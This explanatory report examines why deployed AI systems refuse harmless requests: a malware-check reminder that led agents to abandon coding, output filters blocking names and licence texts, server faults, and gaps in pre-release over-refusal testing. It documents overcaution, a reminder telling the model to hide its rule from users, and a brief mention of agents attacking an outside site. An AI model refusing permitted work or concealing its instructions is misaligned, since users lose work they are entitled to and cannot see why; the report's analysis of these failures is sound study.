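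A poster on the forum Hacker News described such a refusal in the thread *Regression*. The poster was using Claude Managed Agents, an Anthropic service, to write code at work. Each time an agent read a file, the service attached an instruction to check it for malware. The agent concluded that the file was not malware, but then quit because it took the instruction to forbid writing any code. The poster's employer paid for every session in which this happened.

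Users would have had trouble finding the cause, since the reminder also included an instruction not to mention it. According to Rentier Digital, they saw a polite refusal that referred to "system rules" and assumed that their own prompt had caused it. Automatic fallback would not have helped, because only a classifier's refusal triggers it on the API, and here the model itself refused.

Rentier Digital cites a developer who recorded Claude Code's traffic and found 10,040 copies of the reminder sent to one user in 32 days, or about 314 a day. If only one in a thousand had led to a refusal, this user would have had a refusal about every three days. None of the files was malware, which isn't surprising for one programmer's work and doesn't show that the reminder never stopped an attacker.

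The problem probably grew in April because Opus 4.7 reads instructions more literally than earlier models, which turned an old flaw in the reminder's wording into a cause of refusals. The reminder was probably in use well before Opus 4.7 came out, since the traffic count comes from issue 17601, a much earlier entry than issue 53207, which reported the two separate rules. Earlier models must usually have edited the files despite the reminder, or Claude Code would have been nearly useless.

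A similar fault appeared at Bolt, a service that builds web applications from written requests. Bolt reported on its status page that Opus 4.7 sometimes commented on whether ordinary code was "malicious" or "benign", and in some cases paused or failed to finish the task. Bolt called this a formatting issue and did not mention a reminder, so the connection to the earlier fault is a guess based on similar symptoms. It told users to switch to Opus 4.6 or Sonnet until it deployed a fix.

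## Fixed filters and software faults that look like a change in the model

Some parts of a deployed system process text without interpreting it. A fixed filter blocks any text that matches an entry on a list, such as a name or a passage from a book. Serving software passes requests between servers. When one of these parts goes wrong, users often conclude that the model has changed.

### Names that ChatGPT could not write

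In late November 2024, users found that OpenAI's ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". When they asked who he was, the reply stopped partway, the text already on the screen vanished and an error message appeared, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that the chat ended if the name appeared anywhere in a prompt, or if users asked about either of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley.

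OpenAI first said that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name and prevented it from appearing in responses", and confirmed a fix. At least four other names, including those of the two professors, still triggered the error after that, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*.

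These statements don't explain how the tool worked, and the term "block list" comes from a reporter, but the behaviour fits a fixed filter on the output. ChatGPT had already begun to answer, so the model had not declined. Something outside the model probably stopped the text when the name appeared. Such a filter checks for a match as each new word arrives, so it would let "David" through and remove the reply once "Mayer" followed. Many people share the name, and a filter that only compares letters can't distinguish between them.

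Nobody outside OpenAI has established why it flagged these names. Both professors' work is cited in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, but a reporter whose article is also in the AI Incident Database tried the names of other authors cited there and got no error. ChatGPT could also write the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation.

A developer can correct a fixed filter quickly, since deleting an entry requires no retraining. But each deletion unblocks only one name, which would explain why "David Mayer" worked again while the professors' names stayed blocked.

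### A copyright filter and a book in the public domain

Anthropic filters Claude's output for copied text. When the filter blocks an answer, the user sees the error "Output blocked by content filtering policy". Anthropic explains in *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?* that these blocks generally come from its efforts to stop Claude from reproducing existing material, and are not a judgment on whether the content is appropriate. The page does not explain how the filter recognises such material.

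The AI Downside's *'Responsible AI at Work'* (2026), a collection of complaints from the forum Hacker News, includes a user's 2026 report that Claude had blocked an attempt to convert a book of poems to text. Another commenter, smitop, replied that the book had entered the public domain in the United States on January 1, 2026, and that Anthropic "probably" doesn't remove works from the filter automatically when their copyright expires. The AI Downside presents this guess as fact and blames an outdated filter, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have confirmed the explanation.

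The filter may not take copyright status into account. In May 2026, freedomben reported in *Tell HN* that Claude had refused to add the AGPLv3, a common open-source software licence, to three projects. The user reproduced the error four times. Anyone may copy this licence word for word, and programmers do so routinely, so an expired copyright can't explain the block. A filter that stops any long copy of a known text would explain why both the licence and the poems were blocked.

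In September 2025, mccoyb reported the same error with a related licence in *Claude Code fails to fetch or create the GPL v3.0 license*. Claude could write the licence out once the user had pasted its full text into the prompt, so the filter may make an exception for text that the user supplies.

The block on the poems was an over-refusal if Anthropic wants the filter only to prevent copyright infringement. But its reference to "pre-existing materials" suggests that it wants to prevent the copying of existing text in general. If so, the filter worked as intended.

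Users can easily mistake an old filter for a new rule. In the Cursor forum thread *How to turn this off?*, a programmer who kept getting this error assumed that somebody had introduced an aggressive policy "in the last few days". Licence texts were already triggering the error in September 2025, but someone who had never asked Claude to reproduce a known text would have had no reason to see it. The programmer may still be right, because a developer can add entries to a filter at any time.

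A similar complaint about OpenAI probably has a different cause. In *Account guardrails are blocking OPEN-DOMAIN text ((urgent))*, a user reported that OpenAI's system blocked a freely available text as copyrighted, while somebody in another country got the full text minutes later with the same prompt. A fixed filter should treat identical answers alike, so either the answers differed or the block also depended on something else, such as the user's account or region.

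### Three server faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic has published two detailed reports on software faults in its services that made Claude do tasks worse, not refuse them. The reports show what a fault introduced by an update looks like to users, and such a fault could affect refusals in the same way.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults.

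| Fault | Models | Dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 until a fix on September 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4 and 4.1, Sonnet 4 | August 25 to 28 for Opus, to September 2 for Sonnet | Not published |
| Compiler bug | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | August 25 or 26 (the report gives both) until September 4 for Haiku and September 12 for Opus 3 | Not published |

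The routing fault involved two groups of servers, one for ordinary requests and one that Anthropic was preparing for a context window of a million tokens. The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. From August 5, some short requests went to the long-context servers and got worse answers.

On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across the servers, unintentionally sent more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of requests were misrouted, twenty times the original share, although nobody had changed the model.

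The fault affected users unevenly. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Because the routing was "sticky", follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got poor answers through a whole conversation. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Google's it stayed below 0.0004%, so a company that bought Claude there would have had almost no reason to believe the complaints.

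If the wrong servers had been running an outdated safety classifier, the same fault would have blocked some users on every turn while others got answers to the same questions.

The corrupted output came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the text. A user writing in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of an answer, or an obvious syntax error in code. Anthropic undid the change on September 2.

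The compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a chip, had a bug involving mismatched number formats. Claude computed token probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler made some steps of token selection run in a more precise 32-bit format. Probabilities of 0.4100 and 0.4104, for example, both round to about 0.4102 in the 16-bit format and tie, while in the 32-bit format the second is higher. Different steps could therefore identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration.

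Anthropic had noticed the missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 it repaired the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and this method sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain model configurations and batch sizes. A batch is the set of requests that a chip processes together, so the quality of an answer could depend on how many other requests the chip was handling. Anthropic rolled back the August change and switched to an exact method, which is slightly slower.

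If a bug like this dropped the token that would have started a helpful answer, the model might begin with "I can't" and refuse instead, though Anthropic reports no such case.

### Why the cause took weeks to find

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

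Its tests missed the faults. An average score can hide them just as it hides a pocket of refusals. Suppose a misrouted question is 10 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average score falls by 0.08 points. At 16% it falls by 1.6 points. On a test of 1,000 questions with a usual score of 80%, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 1.3 points,

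so chance alone often moves the score by about that much. Even the worst hour would barely have stood out, and only if the test had gone through the same servers as users' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems. It also notes that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which hides the mistake from a test that scores only the final result.

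Each fault caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints together looked like random deterioration. Complaints jumped on August 29, but engineers didn't immediately connect them with a load-balancing change that seemed routine. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The compiler bug was particularly hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result.

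Anthropic's notices in *Model output quality* (2025) show how its understanding of the faults developed. On September 9 the company said it had resolved two faults and was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. Three days later it added Opus 3 to the models affected by one of the two faults. Its full report on September 17 listed three faults. A user who read only the first notice could have concluded that any remaining problems came from the model.

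Anthropic also needed time to fix the routing after it found the cause. It began deploying the fix on September 4, finished on its own platform and Google's by September 16, and reached Amazon's service by September 18.

### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

The other report is Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026. It traces another series of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The changes did not affect customers who used the API directly.

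On March 4, Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting controls how long the model thinks before it answers. At the high setting, some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. After the change, other users found Claude less intelligent. They could raise the effort themselves, but most kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

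The second cause was a bug in how Claude Code handled old reasoning. As Claude works, its reasoning stays in the conversation so that it can later refer back to why it made an edit. Anthropic also keeps recently processed text in a temporary cache, which makes the next request cheaper, and empties the cache after a period of inactivity. A user who returns after an hour therefore pays to process the whole conversation again. On March 26, Anthropic tried to reduce that cost by clearing the old reasoning once, when the user came back.

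The software should have cleared Claude's earlier reasoning once after a break, but a bug made it do so on every turn for the rest of the session. Suppose a programmer completes ten turns in the morning and comes back after lunch. On turn 11, Claude should lose the morning's reasoning and then start accumulating it again. With the bug, Claude has only the most recent block of reasoning on turn 15 and has lost its reasons for the edits in turns 11 to 13. If the programmer sends a message while Claude is using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappears.

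Users said the model was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The clearing also made later requests miss the cache, and Anthropic believes this is why some people used up their allowances faster than expected. The bug affected only programmers who had left a session idle for at least an hour, and Anthropic fixed it on April 10.

The remaining change was a line in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so on April 16 Anthropic told it to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no harm in weeks of internal testing. Engineers then ran a broader set of tests, removing lines of the prompt to measure their effect, and found that the instruction lowered scores on one evaluation by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed it on April 20.

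A user would have had difficulty finding the cause. From March 26 to April 7, lower effort and the reasoning bug could both affect the same session. Between April 10 and 16, none of the three changes was active. Then the length limit arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7, which brought new cyber safeguards and interpreted instructions such as the malware reminder more literally. A user who compared Claude Code on April 15 and April 17 could not have separated the effects of these changes.

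Anthropic had trouble separating them too. It began investigating in early March, but at first neither staff use nor its tests reproduced the problems users reported. The reasoning bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of testing. An unrelated change in how Claude Code displays reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, and an internal experiment made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version.

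Other faults have affected only one feature or some of a model's customers. *Incident History* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status notices, records that for almost ten hours on April 22 and 23, 2026, Claude gave worse answers only to certain requests for structured outputs, which follow a fixed format that another program can read. That August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra gave some customers incomplete or malformed answers for about ten and a half hours, according to IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026).

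### Whether a serving fault has caused refusals

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a case in which it traced a wave of policy refusals to a serving or routing fault. The closest is an OpenAI incident on July 29, 2026. *Elevated error rates with the invalid_prompt error code* (2026) records a rise in that error, which OpenAI ended in about 85 minutes.

OpenAI's API returns this error code when it flags a prompt as a possible violation of its usage policy, so many affected customers probably saw what looked like refusals. The quick recovery suggests OpenAI reversed a faulty change or repaired a component, since retraining a model would normally take longer. But OpenAI didn't say what the cause was, and a badly set classifier could have produced the same errors as a software fault.

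An earlier series of complaints followed the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. In the forum thread *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?*, a customer reported getting a policy error after sending the model the single word "Hello" directly through the API. The same request failed again six days later, and a second organisation reported the same result. Unlike the "hello" that Claude Code sent to Fable 5, this request didn't include an application's system prompt or tool names, which could have triggered a classifier.

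A member of OpenAI's support staff replied that classifiers sometimes catch safe prompts by mistake. That doesn't explain why "Hello" kept failing for particular customers, who reported no such problem with GPT-4 models. The staff member also said that OpenAI uses the same error message for content rules, classifiers and account restrictions, which suggests a better explanation. These customers may have had a restriction they didn't know about, or a fault in their account records. OpenAI never gave a cause in the thread, and support staff later closed one request because the customer hadn't sent the details they asked for.

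Customers had described the same problem with OpenAI's older o1 models. *Your prompt was flagged as potentially violating our usage policy* describes a prompt that failed on one customer's account but worked on a friend's. Another customer wrote in *O1 model error and no support from openai* that OpenAI had eventually admitted the problem was its own. In *Databricks AI_QUERY fails with certain OpenAI models*, a user asked o1-mini for the capital of the United Kingdom and got the policy error on some attempts but not others. The question never changed, so something else in the system must have varied, perhaps the server or the outcome of a borderline check, but none of these accounts identifies what it was.

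OpenAI has explained some faults that stopped valid requests in other ways. On June 2, 2026, its servers wrongly rejected requests to Codex with the error that normally means a customer has sent too many (OpenAI, 2026). In May 2023, an incorrect change to a safety classifier's configuration made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 unavailable for about 25 minutes, until OpenAI undid the change (OpenAI, 2023). If the change had made the classifier flag ordinary requests instead, users would have seen refusals suddenly increase even though the models had not changed.

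## Why tests before release miss pockets of refusals

Developers test new models for over-refusal before release, and the results usually look excellent. Claude Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests in Anthropic's own test, according to the company's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1. In the anonymous author's test, Fable 5 blocked 43 of 120 exam questions. These figures can both be right because Anthropic tested the model with its production classifiers switched off, while the anonymous author tested the whole system that customers were using.

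### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

A test set for over-refusal consists of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as the video game question "How do I kill someone in Call of Duty?" Testers send each prompt to the model and record whether it refuses. A person can grade the replies, but more often a program searches them for phrases like "I can't" or another model judges them.

Testers also send harmful prompts, because it is easy to make a model refuse fewer harmless prompts by letting it answer more harmful ones, or to block more harmful prompts by refusing more harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues report that a jailbreak defence called RB cut the success rate of attacks on Llama 3 8B to 5.46%, but that the model refused 75.96% of harmless prompts with the defence in place. A developer who tested only the attacks would have missed those refusals.

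Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, one of the first such sets, in 2023. It has 250 harmless prompts that people wrote by hand and experts checked, plus harmful prompts for contrast. Cui and colleagues generated the prompts for OR-Bench automatically in 2024. CoCoNot combines the two approaches, using GPT-4 to help develop 379 harmless prompts from handwritten examples.

The choice of test set can matter more than the choice of model. Qi and colleagues tested three released models on three test sets before applying their own remedy.

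| Model | XSTest | OKTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.2% | 25.3% | 67.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.6% | 27.3% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.0% | 9.7% | 30.6% |

Llama 3 refused only 13 of the 250 XSTest prompts but two thirds of those in OR-Bench. It looks far less cautious than Gemma 2 on XSTest but about equally cautious on OKTest. These rates don't measure how often users would meet a refusal, because the tests use questions that sound criminal, and most people seldom ask those.

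Newer test sets cover narrower fields. In 2026, AOR-Bench tested spoken requests and BioSecBench-Refusal tested agents that work on biology. On the older OR-Bench-Hard, Jordan's results give Claude Opus 5, a current model, a refusal rate of 6.2% when the classifier's blocks are left out. Anthropic's test of Opus 5, also without classifiers, gives 0.09%, about a seventieth of that. Most of this gap probably comes from the prompts, because those in OR-Bench-Hard are difficult for models.

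### Refusal rates in the latest system cards

Anthropic's test uses single-message prompts that cover 16 areas of its usage policy in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Anthropic runs it once through the API with no system prompt and once with the system prompt of its chat application, claude.ai.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai |
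|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Every model refuses more harmless requests on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions. For Fable 5.1, the rise in over-refusal is small, and the same instructions increase the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 94.67% to 99.53%. But the comparison shows that a system prompt alone can change the over-refusal rate, and most businesses on the API write their own system prompts.

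Anthropic pools the seven languages. If they have equal numbers of prompts, all of Fable 5.1's refusals on claude.ai could be in one language, whose speakers would then see a rate of

7 × 0.34% = 2.4%.

The refusals could all fall in one policy area in one language. If the 16 areas are also equal in size, the rate there would be 16 × 7 × 0.34%, or 38%, and the published average would still be 0.34%. Nothing suggests that the refusals are that concentrated, and Anthropic publishes separate rates for a few areas. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 refused 0.17% of harmless requests about child safety and 0.45% of those about suicide and self-harm. Still, a user who reports that Claude won't work in Russian can't check the complaint against the overall figure.

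Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on September 22. The summary of the model's *System Card* (2026) says it "rarely over-refused benign requests". The summary also mentions a temporarily wider safety margin in the cyber classifiers, which would block more harmless security requests even if the model would have answered them.

OpenAI also tests without its system-level safeguards. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) charts safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and GPT-6 Astra does better than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on both. OpenAI also says Astra is less likely to refuse harmless requests or lecture the user. The accompanying text gives no refusal rate, number of prompts or breakdown by language, so readers can't compare Astra with the Claude models.

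Jordan's count of written refusals is an outside measure of Google's models, but many of his prompts were harmful, so it doesn't show how often the models refuse harmless requests.

### How many prompts it takes to find a pocket

Suppose a pocket makes up 0.1% of a model's traffic, and a tester draws prompts at random from that traffic. The chance that n prompts include at least one from the pocket is

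1 − (1 − 0.001)^n.

For this to reach 95%, n must be at least

ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995.

The tester therefore needs about 3,000 prompts to be fairly sure of drawing even one from the pocket. If the model refuses only 70% of the requests in the pocket, the tester needs about 4,280 prompts for the same chance of seeing a refusal. The tester would learn very little from a single refusal among thousands of answers.

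Measuring the refusal rate within the pocket takes many more. To estimate it to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, the tester needs up to

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² = 96

prompts from the pocket, which means drawing about 96,000 at random.

The tester could also compare the new model's average refusal rate with the old one's. If the old model refuses 1% of all requests and the new one differs only in refusing everything in the pocket, the average rises to 1.1%. The tester would need about 166,000 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, according to the usual formula for comparing two rates.

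Anthropic's test may be large enough to find such a pocket. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of prompts behind its rates, but it gives Fable 5.1's rate on claude.ai as 0.34%, with a margin of 0.06 percentage points. If that margin is a 95% confidence interval, it implies about 36,000 independent responses. A random sample of 36,000 prompts from traffic would include about 36 from the pocket. But the test prompts come from sensitive policy areas, so the test may include no prompts from a pocket in school biology or in the names of database servers.

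Sampling by subject takes far fewer prompts than random sampling if the tester knows which subjects to try. With 100 prompts on a subject, the tester has a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal even if the true refusal rate is only 3%. The anonymous author needed 15 questions to find that Fable 5 blocked high-school biology. In a random sample of several thousand requests, the same problem might have appeared as a handful of scattered refusals. However, the number of groups to test grows quickly when the tester combines subjects with languages, tools and kinds of wording. Fifty subjects in seven languages with ten tool setups make 3,500 groups, and testing each group with 100 prompts would take 350,000 prompts.

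### What the test prompts leave out

A larger sample wouldn't catch refusals that appear only after more than one message. Anthropic tests long conversations, but in them a simulated user gradually steers the model towards something harmful, and the score depends on whether the model behaves appropriately. These tests don't measure how often the model refuses a programmer who makes 50 harmless requests in one conversation.

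Tests can also miss refusals caused by text outside the user's message. In the "hello" blocks, Claude Code supplied everything except the greeting, so sending the greeting alone through the API could never have reproduced them. Even the claude.ai test uses a "near-final" system prompt, so a late edit could change the refusal rate. Qi and colleagues show that small changes can matter. When they gave Qwen3 8B short system prompts that ranked helpfulness and safety differently, the ones that stressed safety made it refuse more harmless requests.

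Some developers do test models with tools. Anthropic found that, on cyber-related tasks in Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused legitimate ones more often. Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison. But that comparison again left out the production safeguards, so a security engineer may well find Opus 5.5 less helpful than it was in the test.

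Refusals can also depend on the user's account. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it flags as potentially high-risk. It also applies stricter limits on subjects such as eating disorders and sexual content when it believes a user is under 18. A test at the ordinary settings would miss refusals that occur because OpenAI wrongly flagged a security researcher or mistook an adult for a teenager. OpenAI's own tests for under-18s measure how well Astra follows the stricter rules, so they don't help find adults who get those rules by mistake.

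#### Prompts the model has already seen

Public test prompts can end up in a model's training data. Lu and colleagues took the 250 harmless prompts for their contrastive training from XSTest, which they also list among their five tests of over-refusal. A good XSTest score after that training may therefore be partly due to the model having already seen the prompts. Their results on OR-Bench don't have this problem.

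Overlap between test prompts and training data would be harder to see in a commercial model. XSTest has been public since 2023, and Anthropic trained Fable 5.1 partly on public internet text, with a cutoff of June 2026. That text may have included the XSTest prompts and discussion of why they are harmless. The model could then answer the XSTest question about killing a Python process and still refuse a new question with the same structure. A developer can avoid this by keeping its test prompts private, but then outsiders can't repeat the test.

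#### Graders that miss partial help

Anthropic counts an over-refusal when the model declines to engage with a harmless prompt, but a reply can engage and still leave out what the user needed. In one of Anthropic's tests on harmful requests, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose but explained in detail how to make an injection safer. If it gave the same reply to a nurse with a legitimate question, a grader looking for a refusal to engage could easily count it as an answer.

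Keyword graders also miss vague replies, because these needn't contain "sorry" or "I can't". In their study of cyber defence requests, Campbell and colleagues counted generic advice without usable detail as a refusal, which makes their rates hard to compare with Anthropic's. The drawback of stricter grading is that someone has to decide how much detail a harmless question deserves.

#### Safeguards that change after the test

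A developer can replace a classifier in a day without changing the model. Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic found very low over-refusal in its policy areas. That finding may still hold for the model, but the classifiers around it changed at least twice in the following two months, once to catch a cyber technique and once to allow more biology requests, so a refusal rate measured in June could not describe the product in both July and August.

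The wider safety margin on Opus 5.5 is meant to be temporary, so Anthropic expects how often users are refused to change too. OpenAI also says it keeps monitoring after launch and adjusts its safeguards as needed. These changes can reduce refusals overall but still create a pocket of refusals that only a new test of the whole system would find.

### Replaying past traffic

Real past requests contain much of what invented prompts lack, including long conversations, files and tool calls. OpenAI has given the most detailed account of how it replays them. Before releasing Astra, it took 54,218 tasks its own employees had given to Codex and followed four steps.

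1. It kept each conversation fixed up to the model's final turn.
2. It had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new final turn, with the system prompt and software that Codex uses in production.
3. Another model simulated the replies from tools, and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the employee's files.
4. A monitor read each new turn and flagged misaligned behaviour, such as deleting data without permission.

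To see how realistic the replays were, OpenAI showed a model each original alongside its replay and asked it to pick the original. The model picked Astra's replay 42.6% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns as serious, or 0.063%, so a replay of this size can pick up very rare events. OpenAI used the replay to look for misalignment and reports no refusal rate from it. A monitor for refusals could presumably use the same replays. A pocket that made up 0.1% of the tasks would include about 54 of them, enough for somebody to notice a common subject. But OpenAI's employees write code for an AI company, and their tasks probably include very little toxicology or Hindi. OpenAI warns that internal traffic differs from what customers send.

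Anthropic has replayed customer traffic to test its classifiers. For Fable 5.1, it sampled cyber-related sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a model to pick out the purely defensive ones, such as secure coding or responding to an attack. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, but more than those of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. This result is much closer to a user's experience than the 0% in the table, because it includes blocks by the classifiers.

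The sample contains only traffic related to cybersecurity, so it can't show whether the cyber classifier also reacts to unrelated text, as users of Opus 4.7 reported. It would also leave out people whom the older safeguards had already driven away.

An improvement measured on such a sample may also leave a pocket of refusals unchanged. Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2, released on November 9, triggers about 55% fewer blocks on legitimate requests than Fable 5.1, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). If Fable 5.1 wrongly blocked 100 requests, 20 of them from toxicologists, Fable 5.2 could achieve that reduction by allowing 55 of the other 80 while still blocking all 20 from toxicologists.

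### Shadow deployment and staged release

A developer can also run a new classifier on live traffic without letting it block anything, as Anthropic did in the shadow deployment that Cunningham and colleagues describe. This tests the classifier on current requests with all their added text, and no user loses an answer if it is wrong.

A shadow run gives the developer a list of requests the classifier flagged. Someone still has to sort them into harmful and harmless, then group the harmless ones by subject, language and tool. The developer also can't learn from a shadow run how often a new model would decline in its own words, because the old model is still answering. OpenAI and Google don't appear to have published a comparable account of a classifier's shadow run.

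In a staged release, the developer gives the new system to a few users first. If a pocket of refusals affects 0.3% of all users, a random sample of 1,000 users has a 95% chance of including at least one who is affected. But early users are rarely chosen at random. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28, 2026, and offered it first to selected cyber defenders, with trusted partners to follow, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース8選* (2026). TecAdmin dates its API release to November 10, less than two weeks later. Cyber defenders are well placed to discover that a model refuses to analyse malware, but they would be unlikely to notice that it refuses questions about school biology.

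OpenAI at first restricted use of Astra inside the company, before letting more employees use it as a coding agent. It did this for security after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, so finding refusals was at most a side benefit. Anthropic tried out cyber safeguards on Opus 4.7 and received two months of complaints from programmers before Fable 5 came out, but it could learn little from them about Fable 5's much broader biology block.

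## How a reported refusal is traced to its cause

Tests before release miss many groups of harmless requests that a model refuses, so developers often learn about these refusals from users. Most users can report only that the system refused a harmless request, and any of the layers described so far could have caused the refusal.

### What developers receive

*Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reproduces a June 11, 2026 post in which ClaudeDevs, Anthropic's developer account, listed three ways to report a mistaken block. Claude Code users can type /feedback, chat app users can click thumbs-down on the fallback, and API customers can fill in an appeal form. OpenAI also collects reports of false positives through a /feedback command.

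In-app feedback comes only from people who noticed a block, thought it was a mistake and bothered to report it. A biologist who has read that Anthropic doesn't recommend Fable 5 for professional biology may assume the block was intended and report nothing. A thumbs-down can also be ambiguous. One user replied to ClaudeDevs that anyone who wanted an answer from Opus would have asked Opus, so a thumbs-down from that user might be a complaint about automatic switching rather than the classifier's decision. Still, this feedback is very useful for tracing a cause, because Anthropic's privacy controls limit engineers' access to conversations that users haven't submitted.

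The people who fill out appeal forms are mostly customers with something at stake, such as a company whose product has stopped working. But people can also appeal when the classifier has correctly blocked a harmful request, so a developer can't assume every appeal involves a false positive.

Public issue trackers overrepresent programmers. They also collect complaints with different causes under one heading, because people who see a familiar error message tend to add their own case to the existing report. Public trackers are useful because anyone can read a report and try to reproduce it.

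Refusal codes and traffic counts don't depend on anybody complaining, but they include correct blocks as well as mistaken ones. They can also undercount or overcount problems. If a customer has set up fallback and a classifier blocks the second of 20 messages in a conversation, Anthropic's API normally sends the remaining 18 straight to the weaker model. The log then contains one refusal, although Fable 5 answered only the first message. If a customer without fallback sends the same blocked message five times, the log contains five refusals for one problem.

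### What an API reply records

In the successful reply that Anthropic's API returns for a classifier's block, a field called "stop_reason" has the value "refusal". Another field gives the category, and Anthropic lists five:

- "cyber" covers help with malware, exploits and other cyber harm.
- "bio" covers biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods.
- "frontier_llm" covers help with developing competing AI models.
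- "reasoning_extraction" covers attempts to make the model write out its internal reasoning.
- "general_harms" covers everything else in the usage policy.

The category can also be empty if the refusal fits none of these. According to Bricken and colleagues, a named category identifies the classifier that blocked the request. It can narrow the search for the passage that caused the block. If a greeting is refused with the category "bio", for example, the developer should look for biology in the text that the application added.

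The usage record in the reply also shows how far each model got. In an example from Anthropic, the entry for Fable 5 shows 535 input tokens and no output tokens, and the next entry shows 264 output tokens for Opus 4.8. So the classifier stopped the request before Fable 5 wrote anything, and Opus 4.8 wrote the whole answer. If this fallback sends a later message directly to Opus 4.8, the record has no entry for Fable 5, and nothing in the answer marks a switch. Bricken and colleagues therefore told developers to rely on the usage record.

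Anthropic recommends counting both refusals and fallback answers, and raising an alert when the two counts diverge. Suppose Fable 5's classifiers decline 1,000 requests and Opus 4.8 answers 940 of them. The other 60 got no answer. But if Opus 4.8 also answers 500 later messages directly, and these are counted as fallback answers, the count rises to 1,440 and hides the 60 failures. To avoid this, the developer has to leave replies with no entry for Fable 5 out of the fallback count.

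OpenAI's logs also record which model answered, which is how the user in February discovered that GPT-5.2 had replaced GPT-5.3-Codex. A customer in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it may temporarily revoke access to the model if suspicious traffic exceeds a threshold, and that API requests then return a separate error code, "cyber_policy". A customer who gets this code should therefore check the account's recent traffic as well as the latest prompt.

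### Whether Claude Code showed the switch in June

Accounts from June 2026 differ on whether Claude Code told users when it switched them from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. Hyrax (2026), the company behind the hyrax.dev blog, warned of sessions that "silently ran on Opus 4.8". But Anthropic told Claude Code users they would see a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered, according to help text Constellation Research quoted that month. ClaudeDevs also described the cybersecurity and biology fallbacks as already visible.

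The documentation therefore suggests that users can see the switch in ordinary conversations. It describes what the software should do, and a bug could have hidden the notice from some users. However, Famulare complained that Claude Code switched him in nearly every session, which suggests he could see it happening.

Hyrax's warning does apply to automated work. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer's text. A program that saved only the answers would have attributed Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5. According to Anthropic's current guide to Claude Code, a notice appears in the main conversation, so a switch in a sub-agent may still go unnoticed.

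The hidden safeguard against AI research did not switch models. ClaudeDevs explained that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, whereas Anthropic can target a hidden one more narrowly. After the backlash, Anthropic made this safeguard visible and warned that this would cause more false positives while Anthropic improved the classifiers.

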